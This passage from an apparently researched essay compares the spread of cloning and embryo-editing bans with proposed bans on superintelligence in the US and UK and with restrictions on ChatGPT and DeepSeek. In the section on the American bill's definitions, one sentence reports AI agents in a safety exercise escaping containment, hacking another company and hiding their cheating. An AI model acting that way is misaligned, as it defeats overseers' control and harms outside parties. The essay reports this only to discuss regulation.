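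Prosecutors instead used Article 336 of the criminal code, which punishes people who practise medicine without a qualification. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen fined He Jiankui 3 million yuan and sentenced him to three years in prison, the longest term Article 336 allows where the circumstances are "serious". The charge depended on his not being a doctor, so a licensed fertility specialist who had done the same thing would have been harder to convict.

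China closed that gap in 2021 by adding an offence to Article 336. It covers implanting edited or cloned human embryos in a person or an animal, and edited or cloned animal embryos in a person, and carries up to seven years in prison in the most serious cases. The court had already convicted the scientist under the older offence, although BioEdge's *New Chinese law bans alteration of human genome* calls the new one retrospective legislation that justified his jailing. China's new civil code, which took effect the same year, also requires research on human genes and embryos to be lawful and ethical and not to endanger health.

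The offence gave China a criminal ban on reproductive cloning 24 years after the announcement of Dolly. Dozens of countries passed such bans in the meantime, but China kept to ministry rules until a scandal at home prompted it to legislate. Foreign opinion may also have contributed, since *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* recounts that scientists abroad as well as in China condemned the experiment.

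### Whether other countries changed their laws

Japan is the clearest case of a country that legislated in response. In 2019, after the twins' birth, a government bioethics panel drafted a report calling for discussion of legal controls (Jiji Press, *Japan Eyes Ban on Gene-Edited Babies*, 2025). Japan's guidelines already prohibited research that implanted an edited embryo in a womb, but violations carried no penalty (Kyodo News, *Japan eyes legal ban, penalties on implanting gene-edited human embryos*, 2025).

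Japan's parliament finally passed a law on 17 July 2026 under which anyone who implants an edited embryo in a human or an animal faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to 10 million yen, or both. The law also covers embryos made with eggs or sperm grown from stem cells. Basic research remains legal, but Jiji Press' *Japan Enacts Bill to Regulate Gene-Edited "Designer Babies"* reports that researchers must submit a plan and wait 60 days before starting, during which the government can examine the plan and order changes.

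The Japanese law came more than seven years after the twins were born. Jiji and Kyodo report that the motive was fear of "designer babies", so Japan seems to have acted mainly because it had learned of a danger. Japanese officials may also have wanted to catch up with the many European countries that already had enforceable bans.

In a statement quoted in the survey's appendix, Russia's health ministry said that clinical use of embryo editing was premature and not allowed under existing rules. It added that it was working on the issue partly "in the framework of the formation of a global consensus position". This is one of the few official texts to link a country's future rules to what other countries decide, but that link could equally support relaxing the rules later.

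Beyond China and Japan, it is hard to identify a government that passed a new ban because of He Jiankui. Ireland had been drafting its ban since 2017, before the twins were born. The 2020 survey came too early to capture slow responses, and nobody seems to have published a comparable one since. There may also be few new laws because many countries already had a ban.

Scientific leaders condemned the experiment, but they did not all ask for permanent bans. Some prominent researchers called for a moratorium. The organisers of an international summit on genome editing, which opened in Hong Kong just after the announcement, judged that the risks were too great for clinical trials at that time. But they also thought it was time to define a "responsible translational pathway" towards such trials, a series of steps from the laboratory to patients. Two years later, the National Academies and the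 Royal Society's *Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020) included a chapter on such a pathway for limited uses.

### South Africa's guidelines

South Africa came closest to breaking the international pattern. In May 2024 its National Health Research Ethics Council issued research guidelines with a section on heritable editing that contained no explicit ban. The section required a "clear and compelling scientific and medical rationale" focused on preventing serious disease, and potential benefits that outweighed the risks.

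Few people noticed until October, when Françoise Baylis and Katie Hasson, who co-wrote the 2020 survey, published an article saying that South Africa had changed its guidelines to allow heritable genome editing. The council's chair, Penelope Engel-Hills, responded that neither the guidelines nor the National Health Act legalised it for therapy "in any way", according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *South Africa Does Not Allow Heritable Human Genome Editing*. The press then reported that it was still illegal, for example in Daily Maverick's *Ethics changes notwithstanding, creating genetically modified babies is still illegal in SA* (2024).

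Even their defenders agreed that the guidelines did not permit births at the time. In *In defence of South Africa's National Health Research Ethics Council guidelines*, Thaldar, Soni and colleagues (2025) argued that the conditions ruled out clinical trials until researchers could show that editing was safe and effective. They thought trials should then go ahead under strict oversight. At that point, the guidelines would have let ethics committees approve an edited pregnancy, but only if the Act allowed it.

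Nigeria and Zambia share the clause in section 57(1) of the Act. Part (a) forbids manipulating genetic material, and part (b) forbids activities such as nuclear transfer. The words "for the purpose of the reproductive cloning of a human being" follow on a separate line. Thaldar and colleagues infer from this layout that the phrase limits both parts, and that manipulating genes for any other purpose is therefore legal. Otherwise, they point out, part (a) would outlaw routine work such as isolating DNA from cells. Michèle Ramsay, Michael Pepper and three colleagues replied that legislators plainly intended to prevent live births after genetic manipulation, and that a clause's layout cannot settle whether a new practice is legal.

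Thaldar and colleagues make the stronger argument about layout, because a law that banned all genetic laboratory work would be absurd. But their letter does not discuss section 57(6), quoted in the survey's appendix, which defines reproductive cloning as manipulating genetic material "in order to achieve the reproduction of a human being". Editing an embryo and transferring it to a womb fits those words, even though it does not produce a genetic copy of anyone. On this reading, the Act prohibits heritable editing whichever layout is correct.

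A court might still read the definition more narrowly, because taken literally it could also cover some ordinary fertility treatment. Doctors handle eggs, sperm and embryos during IVF, and nobody thinks IVF is illegal. No court has decided the point. The most defensible conclusion is that South African law probably forbids heritable editing and that the guidelines could not have overridden it.

The council withdrew the section in 2025 and replaced it with a note that the country needed further consultation. More than 115 scientists, lawyers, ethicists and others had met in December 2024 to discuss the matter, and many objected to the approach of Thaldar's group. Ramsay and colleagues argued partly from international guidance, saying that South Africa is part of a global community. Foreign critics had first brought the guidelines to public attention. International expectations seem to have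 helped keep South Africa among the countries that prohibit heritable editing, which is different from persuading a new country to join them.

A further meeting, in Pretoria in October 2026, ended without a decision on whether to permit heritable genome editing. Thaldar argued there that a recent court ruling on choosing a child's sex during IVF supports a constitutional right to reproductive autonomy, and that the state would have to justify any restriction on editing. If courts accept this argument, they could strike down South Africa's prohibition without a vote in parliament.

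### Pressure from better techniques and new companies

In May 2025 the Alliance for Regenerative Medicine, the International Society for Cell & Gene Therapy and the American Society of Gene and Cell Therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing. The limited term left open whether heritable editing might be acceptable later. These organisations' members mostly work on treatments for existing patients, which do not need heritable editing and could suffer from another scandal. AI companies that supported a moratorium on AI development would give up far more, because they would have to stop developing their main product.

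In June 2026, researchers reported editing human zygotes, or single-cell embryos (Tangermann, 2026, *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"*). They used a newer technique, base editing, which The Irish Times' *Recent advances in human embryo gene editing raise more questions* (2026) describes as often superior to earlier CRISPR methods. A base editor changes individual letters of DNA without cutting through both strands. Editing a single-cell embryo helps because every later cell descends from that cell, but an edit that takes effect after the cell divides can still miss some of its descendants.

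Such errors are still hard to test for, because doctors can check a few cells removed from an embryo but cannot check every cell without destroying the embryo. At the Pretoria meeting, Ramsay and the geneticist Janine Scholefield gave the example of an edit meant to prevent liver disease, which would fail if the unedited cells went on to form the liver. Unintended changes elsewhere in the genome could cause new diseases.

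Even if heritable genome editing were safe, few couples would need it to have a child free of inherited disease, so the bans currently prevent very few people from having one. When both parents carry the gene for cystic fibrosis, each conception has a 75 per cent chance of producing a child without the disease, and doctors can test IVF embryos to find an unaffected one. Editing would offer something new only in the very rare cases where every embryo would inherit a disorder. The number of such couples could grow because, according to KSL's *Gene-edited babies are now closer to becoming a reality*, patients who receive gene therapy may live to have children and can still pass on their mutations.

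Some entrepreneurs still see a market. Origin Genomics, a New York start-up founded by Cathy Tie, is testing technology for repairing disease-causing genes in embryos. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that the company aims to prove that the benefits outweigh the risks. American law allows privately funded laboratory work on embryos, so a company can develop the technique in the United States even though the spending clause prevents it from starting a clinical trial.

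To produce a baby, such a company would either need Congress to drop the clause or have to do the last step abroad, as clinics already do with mitochondrial replacement. It would have some choice of country. The United Arab Emirates, for instance, forbids fertility centres to make "non-therapeutic" genetic changes to eggs and sperm, which appears to allow therapeutic ones. But as of November 2026 no country explicitly permitted heritable editing by law, so a company that went abroad would be relying on the absence of a ban or on an untested exception.

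## Bans on AI so far: what has been enacted, proposed and copied

As of December 2026, no country had outlawed the development of frontier AI or superintelligence. In October, Breese (2026) noted in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that politicians had proposed such laws in Britain, the European Union and the United States, but that no legislature had passed one.

Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told his party's conference that the country had in effect banned superintelligence. He argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to train a frontier language model there. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, thought Narayan was "overstating the position". A developer may train on material that it owns or has licensed, and one that copies other people's work is more likely to face a civil lawsuit than a prosecution.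 Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. Copyright law does not forbid any kind of AI, though it may push developers to train abroad.

The best-known prohibitions on AI are in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which took effect in February 2025. They cover uses such as social scoring, building face-recognition databases from images scraped off the internet, and inferring employees' emotions at work. Like the bans on heritable editing, Article 5 prohibits particular uses of a technology but not its development, so a company can obey it and still train a model of any size. The Act does require developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents.

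### The American bill

Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and presented it on 23 September. It would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system would qualify as superintelligence if it could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. It would also qualify if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government.

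The bill would also pause work on less capable systems if they were trained with 10^25 or more operations (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). The pause would start at once and last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public release (Roll Call, 2026, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*).

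In the short run, the pause would probably matter more than the ban. The research group Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, so the threshold is well below what leading companies now use. The pause could also last a long time, because a president who opposed the new department could leave its posts empty.

People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which usually means forced dissolution. The sponsors compare these penalties to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons.

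Some employees of AI companies support the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and a software engineer at Google DeepMind, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). But Republicans controlled Congress when it was introduced, and President Trump describes AI as a race that America must win. Even the Alliance for Secure AI, which praised the sponsors for taking superintelligence seriously, wanted "a more measured approach". The bill had not passed by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Sanders had already introduced a bill to halt the construction of new data centres, which went to committee in March (U.S. Senate, 2026).

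### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher a few minutes to argue for a new law. ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against superintelligence, wrote the draft with help from the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes a domestic ban as a first step towards an international agreement. MPs often don't publish the text of such bills until shortly before the second reading, the first debate on a bill's principles, so ControlAI's draft is the best guide to what Sobel wants.

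That draft, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines a superintelligence as a system that could seriously damage British security because it can overpower, evade or subvert the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Intentionally or recklessly developing one would carry up to life in prison. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and a court would have to order the model destroyed. The ban would bind the Crown, so the armed forces could not build such a system either. The government would have to seek a worldwide prohibition and organise a ministerial meeting on the subject every six months.

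On 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill. They included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, Robin Butler. They also asked Burnham to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue an international agreement. Sobel cites a group of over 125 parliamentarians, but that group supports ControlAI's call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI, which is weaker than a ban.

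On the day Sobel introduced the bill, Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers had rejected a ban as not the "right approach", though they were exploring narrower measures against national security risks. Narayan later said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". The Plaid Cymru MP Ben Lake planned to call for restrictions on superintelligence in a Commons debate on 26 October, according to Mansfield (2026) in *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate*.

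Sobel's bill was listed for its second reading on Friday 13 November. Ten Minute Rule bills usually come low on a Friday's agenda, and once debating time runs out, a single MP can block a bill by objecting. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* says private members' bills very rarely become law because they lack parliamentary time and government support. Sobel's bill had not become law by early December.

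### What each law has to identify

To enforce a ban on transferring cloned embryos, investigators need to know where an embryo came from but need not predict what it will become. The transfer also happens months before a birth, so the law can apply before the outcome it is meant to prevent.

A ban on superintelligence forbids a result that developers cannot fully predict. A company trains a model and then tests what it can do. If the tests show that it is superintelligent, the company has already broken the ban and the dangerous system already exists.

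Legislators also disagree about what the tests should look for. Sobel has proposed two definitions of superintelligence, one in the bill and a different one in an earlier proposal described in ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. S. 2938, an earlier US Senate bill to have the government evaluate advanced AI, contains a third definition, according to Congress Docket's summary.

| Proposal | What makes a system superintelligent |
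|---|---|
| Sanders and Casar's summary, 3 September | Matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could disempower humanity |
| Sanders and Casar's bill, 23 September | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
| Sobel's earlier amendment | Can compromise national security on its own, escape human oversight and upend international stability |
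| ControlAI's draft of Sobel's bill | Could seriously damage British security by defeating or evading the state's forces and agencies |
| S. 2938 | Traits including long-term autonomous operation and superhuman cognitive performance |

The American definition narrowed within three weeks, and the change could decide whether existing models are legal. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released its model Astra. Its president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI*. That term usually means AI that equals humans at most cognitive tasks. If Astra does qualify, it met the bill's original "match or exceed" test. Under the later wording, as Stan reports it, a system that only equals humans would be legal.

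Whether today's models "beat" humans depends on which humans they are compared with. The best models easily outperform an average adult at mathematics, programming or translation. The gap is smaller with specialists, although the evaluation group METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) that the best models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested on coding and optimisation. Press accounts of the definition do not mention which standard a court should use. On a reasonable reading, the strongest models of December 2026 meet the September 3 definition if the standard is an average person, and may well fail the later one if the standard is an expert in each field.

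Scores also depend on how a model is tested. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes results in which GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 with the standard setup and 100 per cent with one adapted to OpenAI's models. The summary's phrase about systems that can "easily be modified" would presumably make the higher score count, in which case a developer could break the law because somebody else found a better way to use its model.

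The second part of the American definition does not compare AI with humans, but nobody can safely test whether a system could overthrow a government. Regulators would have to rely on indirect signs, which the bill calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans and modify its own functions.

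Casar said the bill would ban systems with these characteristics, according to Roll Call, whereas Stan describes the ability to self-modify as a warning sign. The difference matters because existing models can already deceive people. During one safety exercise, over a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment, hacked another company and tried to hide their cheating. If deception alone were enough to trigger the ban, the bill would outlaw many products already on sale.

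The British draft is meant to apply to developers earlier, by restricting work that could lead to superintelligence. It lists four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. If a company's work materially improved one of these skills, a court would presume a substantial risk that the work could lead to superintelligence. Prosecutors would still have to show that the company ignored the risk or acted unreasonably. But a model that gets better at programming will often get better at hacking too, so the presumption could apply to a lot of ordinary product development.

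The draft also makes it a crime to try to automate AI research, again with a maximum sentence of life. The offence covers systems that influence the aims or methods of research without human approval before each major stage. A laboratory could therefore use AI heavily and still comply by having someone approve each stage beforehand, though an inspector would struggle to tell real approval from a formality.

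Computing power is easier to check. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, needs about 29 days to perform 10^25. An inspector could learn the size of the cluster and stop the training before it finished. A computing threshold is therefore the closest AI equivalent to a ban on transferring embryos, but it is less closely tied to danger, because developers keep finding ways to build equally capable models with less computing power. A government that copied another country's threshold would need to keep revising it.

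### Signs of copying between countries

The American and British bills appeared within weeks of each other, but neither seems to have prompted the other. Sanders announced his on 3 September, and ControlAI published its 42-section draft four days later, too soon to have written it in response. The British campaign was also much older. When the House of Lords debated an international moratorium in January 2026, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who had asked for the debate, thanked ControlAI for its support (debate record republished by Parallel Parliament, 2026).

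The texts differ in their definitions, penalties and administration. The American bill would create a department to license advanced AI, while the British draft would give most powers to the home secretary. Both share the idea of precursors. The word "precursor" is not in Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, but it appears in coverage of the bill they presented on 23 September, after ControlAI had published the British draft. The American drafters may have taken the idea from the British text, or both groups may have taken it from earlier writing by campaigners.

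Similar proposals are likely to have a common source because the same group is active in several countries. ControlAI campaigns in Britain, Canada and the United States, and Pinsent Masons reports that the group is working with legislators elsewhere on similar bans. Its founder, Miotti, called for an American ban in the essay discussed earlier. If several parliaments receive bills from the same organisation, their proposals will look alike even if no legislator has paid attention to what other countries did, which is another instance of Galton's problem.

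A mistake in ControlAI's draft could make copying easier to detect in future bills. The clause that sets the penalty for ignoring safety precautions refers to section 13(7), but the offence is in section 13(9). A foreign bill that repeated the error would be as clear a case of copied wording as Venezuela's tax-haven blacklist.

So far, politicians have said little about each other's bills. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, does not mention Britain, and the parts of Sobel's speech that Pinsent Masons quotes do not mention America. Peers in the Lords debate drew on British experience with embryos. According to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), one speaker proposed the "Warnock approach" as a model for AI, and another replied that a Lords committee had recommended it eight years earlier. Mary Warnock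 chaired the inquiry behind Britain's 1990 embryology Act. That Act relied heavily on licensing, so the precedent supports a regulator at least as much as a ban.

None of this can show whether an AI ban would spread, because no country has passed one for others to follow. The hazard model's term for other countries' bans is therefore still zero everywhere. Two narrower restrictions on AI provide better evidence, because governments imposed them and others had the chance to copy them.

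### Italy's block on ChatGPT

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting so much personal data to train its models, and that ChatGPT did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy.

No other EU regulator blocked ChatGPT, though any of them could easily have done so, since all EU countries apply the same data protection law and the product was the same everywhere. Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation on 4 April. On 13 April, Spain's data protection agency opened one too, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, set up a task force on ChatGPT.

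Italy's order probably did influence these decisions, since they followed within two weeks and concerned the same complaints. Other regulators scrutinised ChatGPT but did not block it, which was a much easier step than cutting off a popular service. They also soon had less reason to copy the block, because their countries got some of its benefits without imposing one. OpenAI added privacy information, an age check for Italian users and a form that let people in Europe object to the use of their data for training. Italy let the service return on 28 April, less than a month after the order.

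A ban on developing superintelligence would not end so quickly, because its supporters want it to be permanent. But other governments could again let one country go first and wait to see what its ban achieved.

### Restrictions on DeepSeek

Many more governments restricted DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot. The company released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and within a week its app had become the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store. Officials worried that it sent users' data to China, where the government might obtain it. Some of the earliest restrictions, and a later Czech one, were:

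| Date in 2025 | Government | Restriction |
|---|---|---|
| 30 January | Italy | Ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data |
| 31 January | Texas | Barred the app from state devices |
| 3 February | Taiwan | Barred government agencies from using it |
| 4 February | Australia | Barred it from federal government devices |
| 5–6 February | South Korea | Several ministries blocked it on work computers |
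| 10 February | New York | Barred it from state devices |
| 11 February | Virginia | Barred it from state devices |
| 15 February | South Korea | Suspended new downloads until 28 April |
| 9 July | Czech Republic | Barred its use in public administration |

Four national governments and three American states in this list restricted official use of DeepSeek, and six of the seven did so within 12 days of one another. Only Italy and South Korea restricted the public's access, and South Korea let people who already had the app keep using it. In June, Berlin's data protection commissioner asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek from their German app stores but did not order a block.

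The official restrictions spread mainly because they were easy to adopt. Officials could use other chatbots, no domestic company lost an important product, and ministers could act without a vote in parliament. Many security agencies had also already worked out the rules and arguments in early 2023, when the European Commission, Canada, Britain and Australia barred TikTok, another Chinese-owned app, from official devices.

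It is harder to say how much governments influenced one another. Texas, Taiwan and Australia acted within five days of one another, which suggests separate reactions to the same product, much like the first cloning bans after Dolly. Later adopters had more time to notice foreign examples. When the Czech government acted, five months after the first wave, several allies had already done so. Imitation is plausible, but a warning from the government's own cybersecurity agency had already given it sufficient reason to act.

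Comparing restrictions on the same app helps to separate the effect of a ban's cost from the effect of governments' alarm. Governments worried about the same Chinese company and the same data, but far more of them restricted the app for their own staff than for the public. A ban on AI development would cost a country with a large AI industry much more than either restriction. For a country that builds no frontier AI, the immediate cost could be closer to that of banning an app on government devices. Such a country might therefore copy an AI ban fairly readily, but its decision would do little to slow development.

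### What governments have adopted instead

Governments that want to control frontier AI have mostly chosen rules that let companies keep building it. The EU imposes duties on developers, and California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order to speed up a state law on independent oversight of AI companies. Burnham has promised to use the G20 presidency to develop a "global code" for AI, according to Breese.

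The Trump administration chose voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, six days after Sanders and Casar presented their bill, companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the president. The name is misleading, because the administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. The president ordered federal agencies to adopt the term that same day, but his order left the legal definition of AI unchanged, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anyone who now proposes a "superintelligence ban" in Washington has to explain that they do not mean a ban on all AI.

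On 3 December the White House set the first deadlines, which Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, after the auditors are hired. The commitments are voluntary, so a company that fails an audit will not break the law by continuing to train its next model.

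## Imitation, moral norms and public alarm

People who cite cloning as a precedent usually expect imitation. They think the first national ban would mark AI development as something respectable governments forbid, and that other countries would follow without pressure or payment. There is little direct evidence that cloning bans spread this way. But conditions in the years after Dolly strongly favoured imitation, and AI shares only some of them.

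### How disapproval of cloning became law

Americans disliked the idea of human cloning before 1997, though less uniformly than afterwards. Time's *Cloning* reported that 58 per cent thought it morally wrong in 1993, after researchers in Washington had split human embryos into identical copies. Days after the news about Dolly, the cloned sheep, 89 per cent thought so in a poll of 1,005 adults in CNN/Time's *America* (1997). In that poll, 93 per cent also called cloning humans a bad idea, 69 per cent found the possibility frightening, and 7 per cent said they would clone themselves. The wording may have differed between the 1993 and 1997 polls, but Dolly had clearly made the prospect more vivid.

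Public opinion then changed little. Carroll's *Americans Oppose Human Cloning* reported that when Gallup asked in May 2001 whether "the cloning of humans should or should not be allowed" if it became possible, 89 per cent said it should not. In 2016, according to the Pew Research Center, 81 per cent still called it morally unacceptable.

Most opponents objected on moral grounds. When pollsters asked in 2001 why cloning was a bad idea, about a third of opponents cited their religious beliefs and 22 per cent the threat to individuality, while only 14 per cent said the technology was very dangerous, according to Gallup. Non-religious Americans were nearly as opposed to cloning as religious ones. Moral objections like these don't depend on a forecast, so arguing that cloning would turn out well couldn't weaken them.

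Support for a legal ban was weaker than these figures suggest. In June 1999 only 58 per cent favoured an outright ban on cloning human beings, and the public split 47 to 48 over banning medical research on human cloning. By August 2001, 87 per cent wanted a law against producing a child by cloning, but Beliefnet (2001) found only 60 per cent against cloning embryos for treatments. A poll's sponsor could also matter. In a poll commissioned by America's Catholic bishops a few years later, more than three quarters opposed cloning embryos for any purpose, according to WWRN's *Poll Finds Strong Opposition to Cloning for Any Purpose*.

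International bodies soon gave governments common language for opposing reproductive cloning. In May 1997 the World Health Organization's assembly called cloning people ethically unacceptable. That November UNESCO's member states adopted the Universal Declaration on the Human Genome and Human Rights. Its Article 11 rules out practices "contrary to human dignity, such as reproductive cloning of human beings". The declaration was not binding, and members of the United Nations later failed to agree on a binding convention. But it gave legislators a reason, human dignity, that they could repeat without settling exactly what was wrong with cloning. Japan's cloning law of 2000 and South Korea's bioethics law of 2003 both list protecting human dignity among their purposes.

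The philosopher John Harris complained in 1997 that appeals to human dignity explained very little. He pointed out that identical twins are genetic copies of each other, yet nobody thinks their birth violates anyone's dignity. But the vagueness helped politically, because a Catholic who thought every embryo sacred and a secular doctor worried about birth defects could both vote for a law that protected dignity.

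Scientific bodies also supported a ban. President Clinton's bioethics commission concluded in June 1997 that trying to create a child by cloning was morally unacceptable for the time being, mainly because it was unsafe, and recommended a law that would expire after three to five years. The US National Academies called for a legal ban in 2002. More than 60 science academies from around the world did the same in 2003, but urged governments to exempt research cloning. Many scientists had a practical reason to support a narrow ban, because a scandal over a cloned baby could have led politicians to outlaw their research.

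A legislator who voted to ban reproductive cloning had the support of the public, the churches and scientists, and no employer in the constituency stood to lose anything. When a vote carries so little political risk, a foreign example or a newspaper headline can be enough to persuade a legislator.

### Clonaid and the other announcements

Claims about human cloning made many headlines. In November 2002 Severino Antinori, an Italian fertility doctor, said a woman would give birth to a clone in January. On 27 December Brigitte Boisselier, who ran Clonaid, a company founded by the leader of the Raelians, told reporters in Florida that a cloned girl named Eve had been born the day before. She promised DNA tests, but Michael Guillen, the former television journalist who was to arrange them, gave up within two weeks because he could not get access to the family. He said the announcement might be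 a hoax, and Clonaid never produced any evidence. In January 2004 Panos Zavos said he had transferred a cloned embryo to a woman, who did not become pregnant.

Politicians responded to Clonaid before anyone could check its claim. President Chirac of France called reproductive cloning criminal and contrary to human dignity, and a month later the French Senate voted to create the "crime against the human species" that became law in 2004. In February 2003 the US House of Representatives passed its ban on all human cloning for the second time, by 241 votes to 155. The share in favour was 61 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in 2001. The announcement may have hastened the vote, but it did not increase overall support, and the US Senate still did not act.

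Public alarm could speed up a bill that most legislators already supported, but it could not settle the American dispute over research cloning. A false claim that a cloned baby had been born gave neither side a reason to change its mind about using embryos in research.

### The 14-day limit

A rule about embryo research offers stronger evidence of imitation than the cloning bans do. In 1984 a British committee chaired by Mary Warnock proposed a legal ban on keeping human embryos alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. At about that point the primitive streak appears, a faint line of cells that marks where the body will form. An embryo rarely splits into twins after this, so some people regard it as the beginning of an individual.

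Spain put the 14-day limit into law in 1988, Britain in 1990, Sweden in 1991, Australia in 2002 and Canada in 2004. China adopted it in the 2003 ministry rules. No treaty required this number, and these countries could have picked the day an embryo implants in the womb, about a week after fertilisation, or the later point when the nervous system starts to form. An American advisory board had proposed 14 days in 1979, so Warnock's committee was not the only possible model. Still, so many governments are unlikely to have chosen the same limit without looking at one another's rules.

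The 14-day limit was easy to copy because it was simple to understand, and because it gave scientists legal permission to work on embryos at all while giving their critics a boundary. It also didn't restrict research in practice for three decades, since researchers did not know how to keep an embryo alive that long.

In 2016 teams in Cambridge and New York grew human embryos for 12 or 13 days and stopped because of the 14-day rule. In 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research, whose guidelines many laboratories follow, removed growing embryos past 14 days from its list of forbidden work and recommended that reviewers judge each proposal separately. Two years later the Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the Dutch government, recommended a limit of 28 days. Scientists had accepted the rule for more than thirty years, but began to loosen it within five years after it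 first limited their experiments.

In the Lords debate of January 2026, Lord Hunt offered this history as a model for AI. He credited Baroness Harding, who had raised it three days earlier. She admired Warnock for settling the moral question before the technology was ready, and thought the resulting framework had given British embryo research a competitive advantage. Hunt suggested Britain could gain the same advantage by leading on superintelligence.

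Lord Tarassenko told the House, after talking to colleagues at Britain's AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, that a moratorium would be unenforceable. He still backed Harding's idea of a commission on the ethics of superintelligence, according to Parallel Parliament. Lord Patel also doubted that moratoriums work and preferred measured regulation alongside other countries. Baroness Lloyd, the minister, replied that existing regulators already oversee most AI at the point of use, and promised no new law.

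To work like Warnock's limit, a limit on AI would have to be as easy to check as a date, and far enough ahead of current practice that hardly anyone would lose by it. No proposed limit has both qualities. Inspectors could check the computing threshold in the American bill, but the leading companies passed it years ago. Superintelligence may still lie ahead, but nobody agrees on how to recognise it. In Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues that without a clear test separating today's systems from superintelligent ones, the only effective ban would cover all related research and take existing frontier systems off the market.

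A limit set somewhat above the largest current training runs would be closer to Warnock's limit on embryo research. But it would start to restrict training runs within a year or two, and the experience with embryo research suggests that its supporters could expect pressure to raise it around then.

### Copying without evidence

Governments that copied other countries' cloning bans could not have been learning from the results of those bans. In 2003 a parliament that looked abroad would have found no cloned babies in Germany, which had banned cloning in 1990, and none in countries without a law, so it could not tell whether the German ban had prevented anything. Governments did learn from animal experiments. Dolly showed that cloning was possible, and the many failed embryos showed that it was dangerous.

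The lack of evidence didn't matter much for cloning, because a useless ban would have done little harm. With AI, governments would have more reason to wait. If a country with a large AI industry banned frontier development, others would soon see researchers and investment leave, but they would not see the disaster the ban was meant to avert. If no superintelligence appeared anywhere, sceptics could say it had never been close, and if a rival built one safely, the ban would look like a blunder.

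The evidence would therefore tend to discourage other countries from copying the ban, even if it was wise. The main exception would again be a country with no frontier developers, because a ban would not require it to give up any existing development.

### The statement on superintelligence

The closest thing to a common formula for an AI ban is the statement that the Future of Life Institute organised in October 2025. It calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", lasting until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely and controlled, and until the public strongly supports building it. Its signatories included Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, the conservative commentators Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, and Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI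 advisor call for superintelligence ban*. By January 2026 some 800 prominent people and more than 100,000 others had signed, Baroness Foster told the Lords.

Like the coalition against cloning, the statement united people who rarely support the same political causes, such as Bannon and Rice. The host of The Cognitive Revolution noted that the head of Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer, also signed. But these people signed as individuals, whereas the academies that opposed reproductive cloning did so as institutions.

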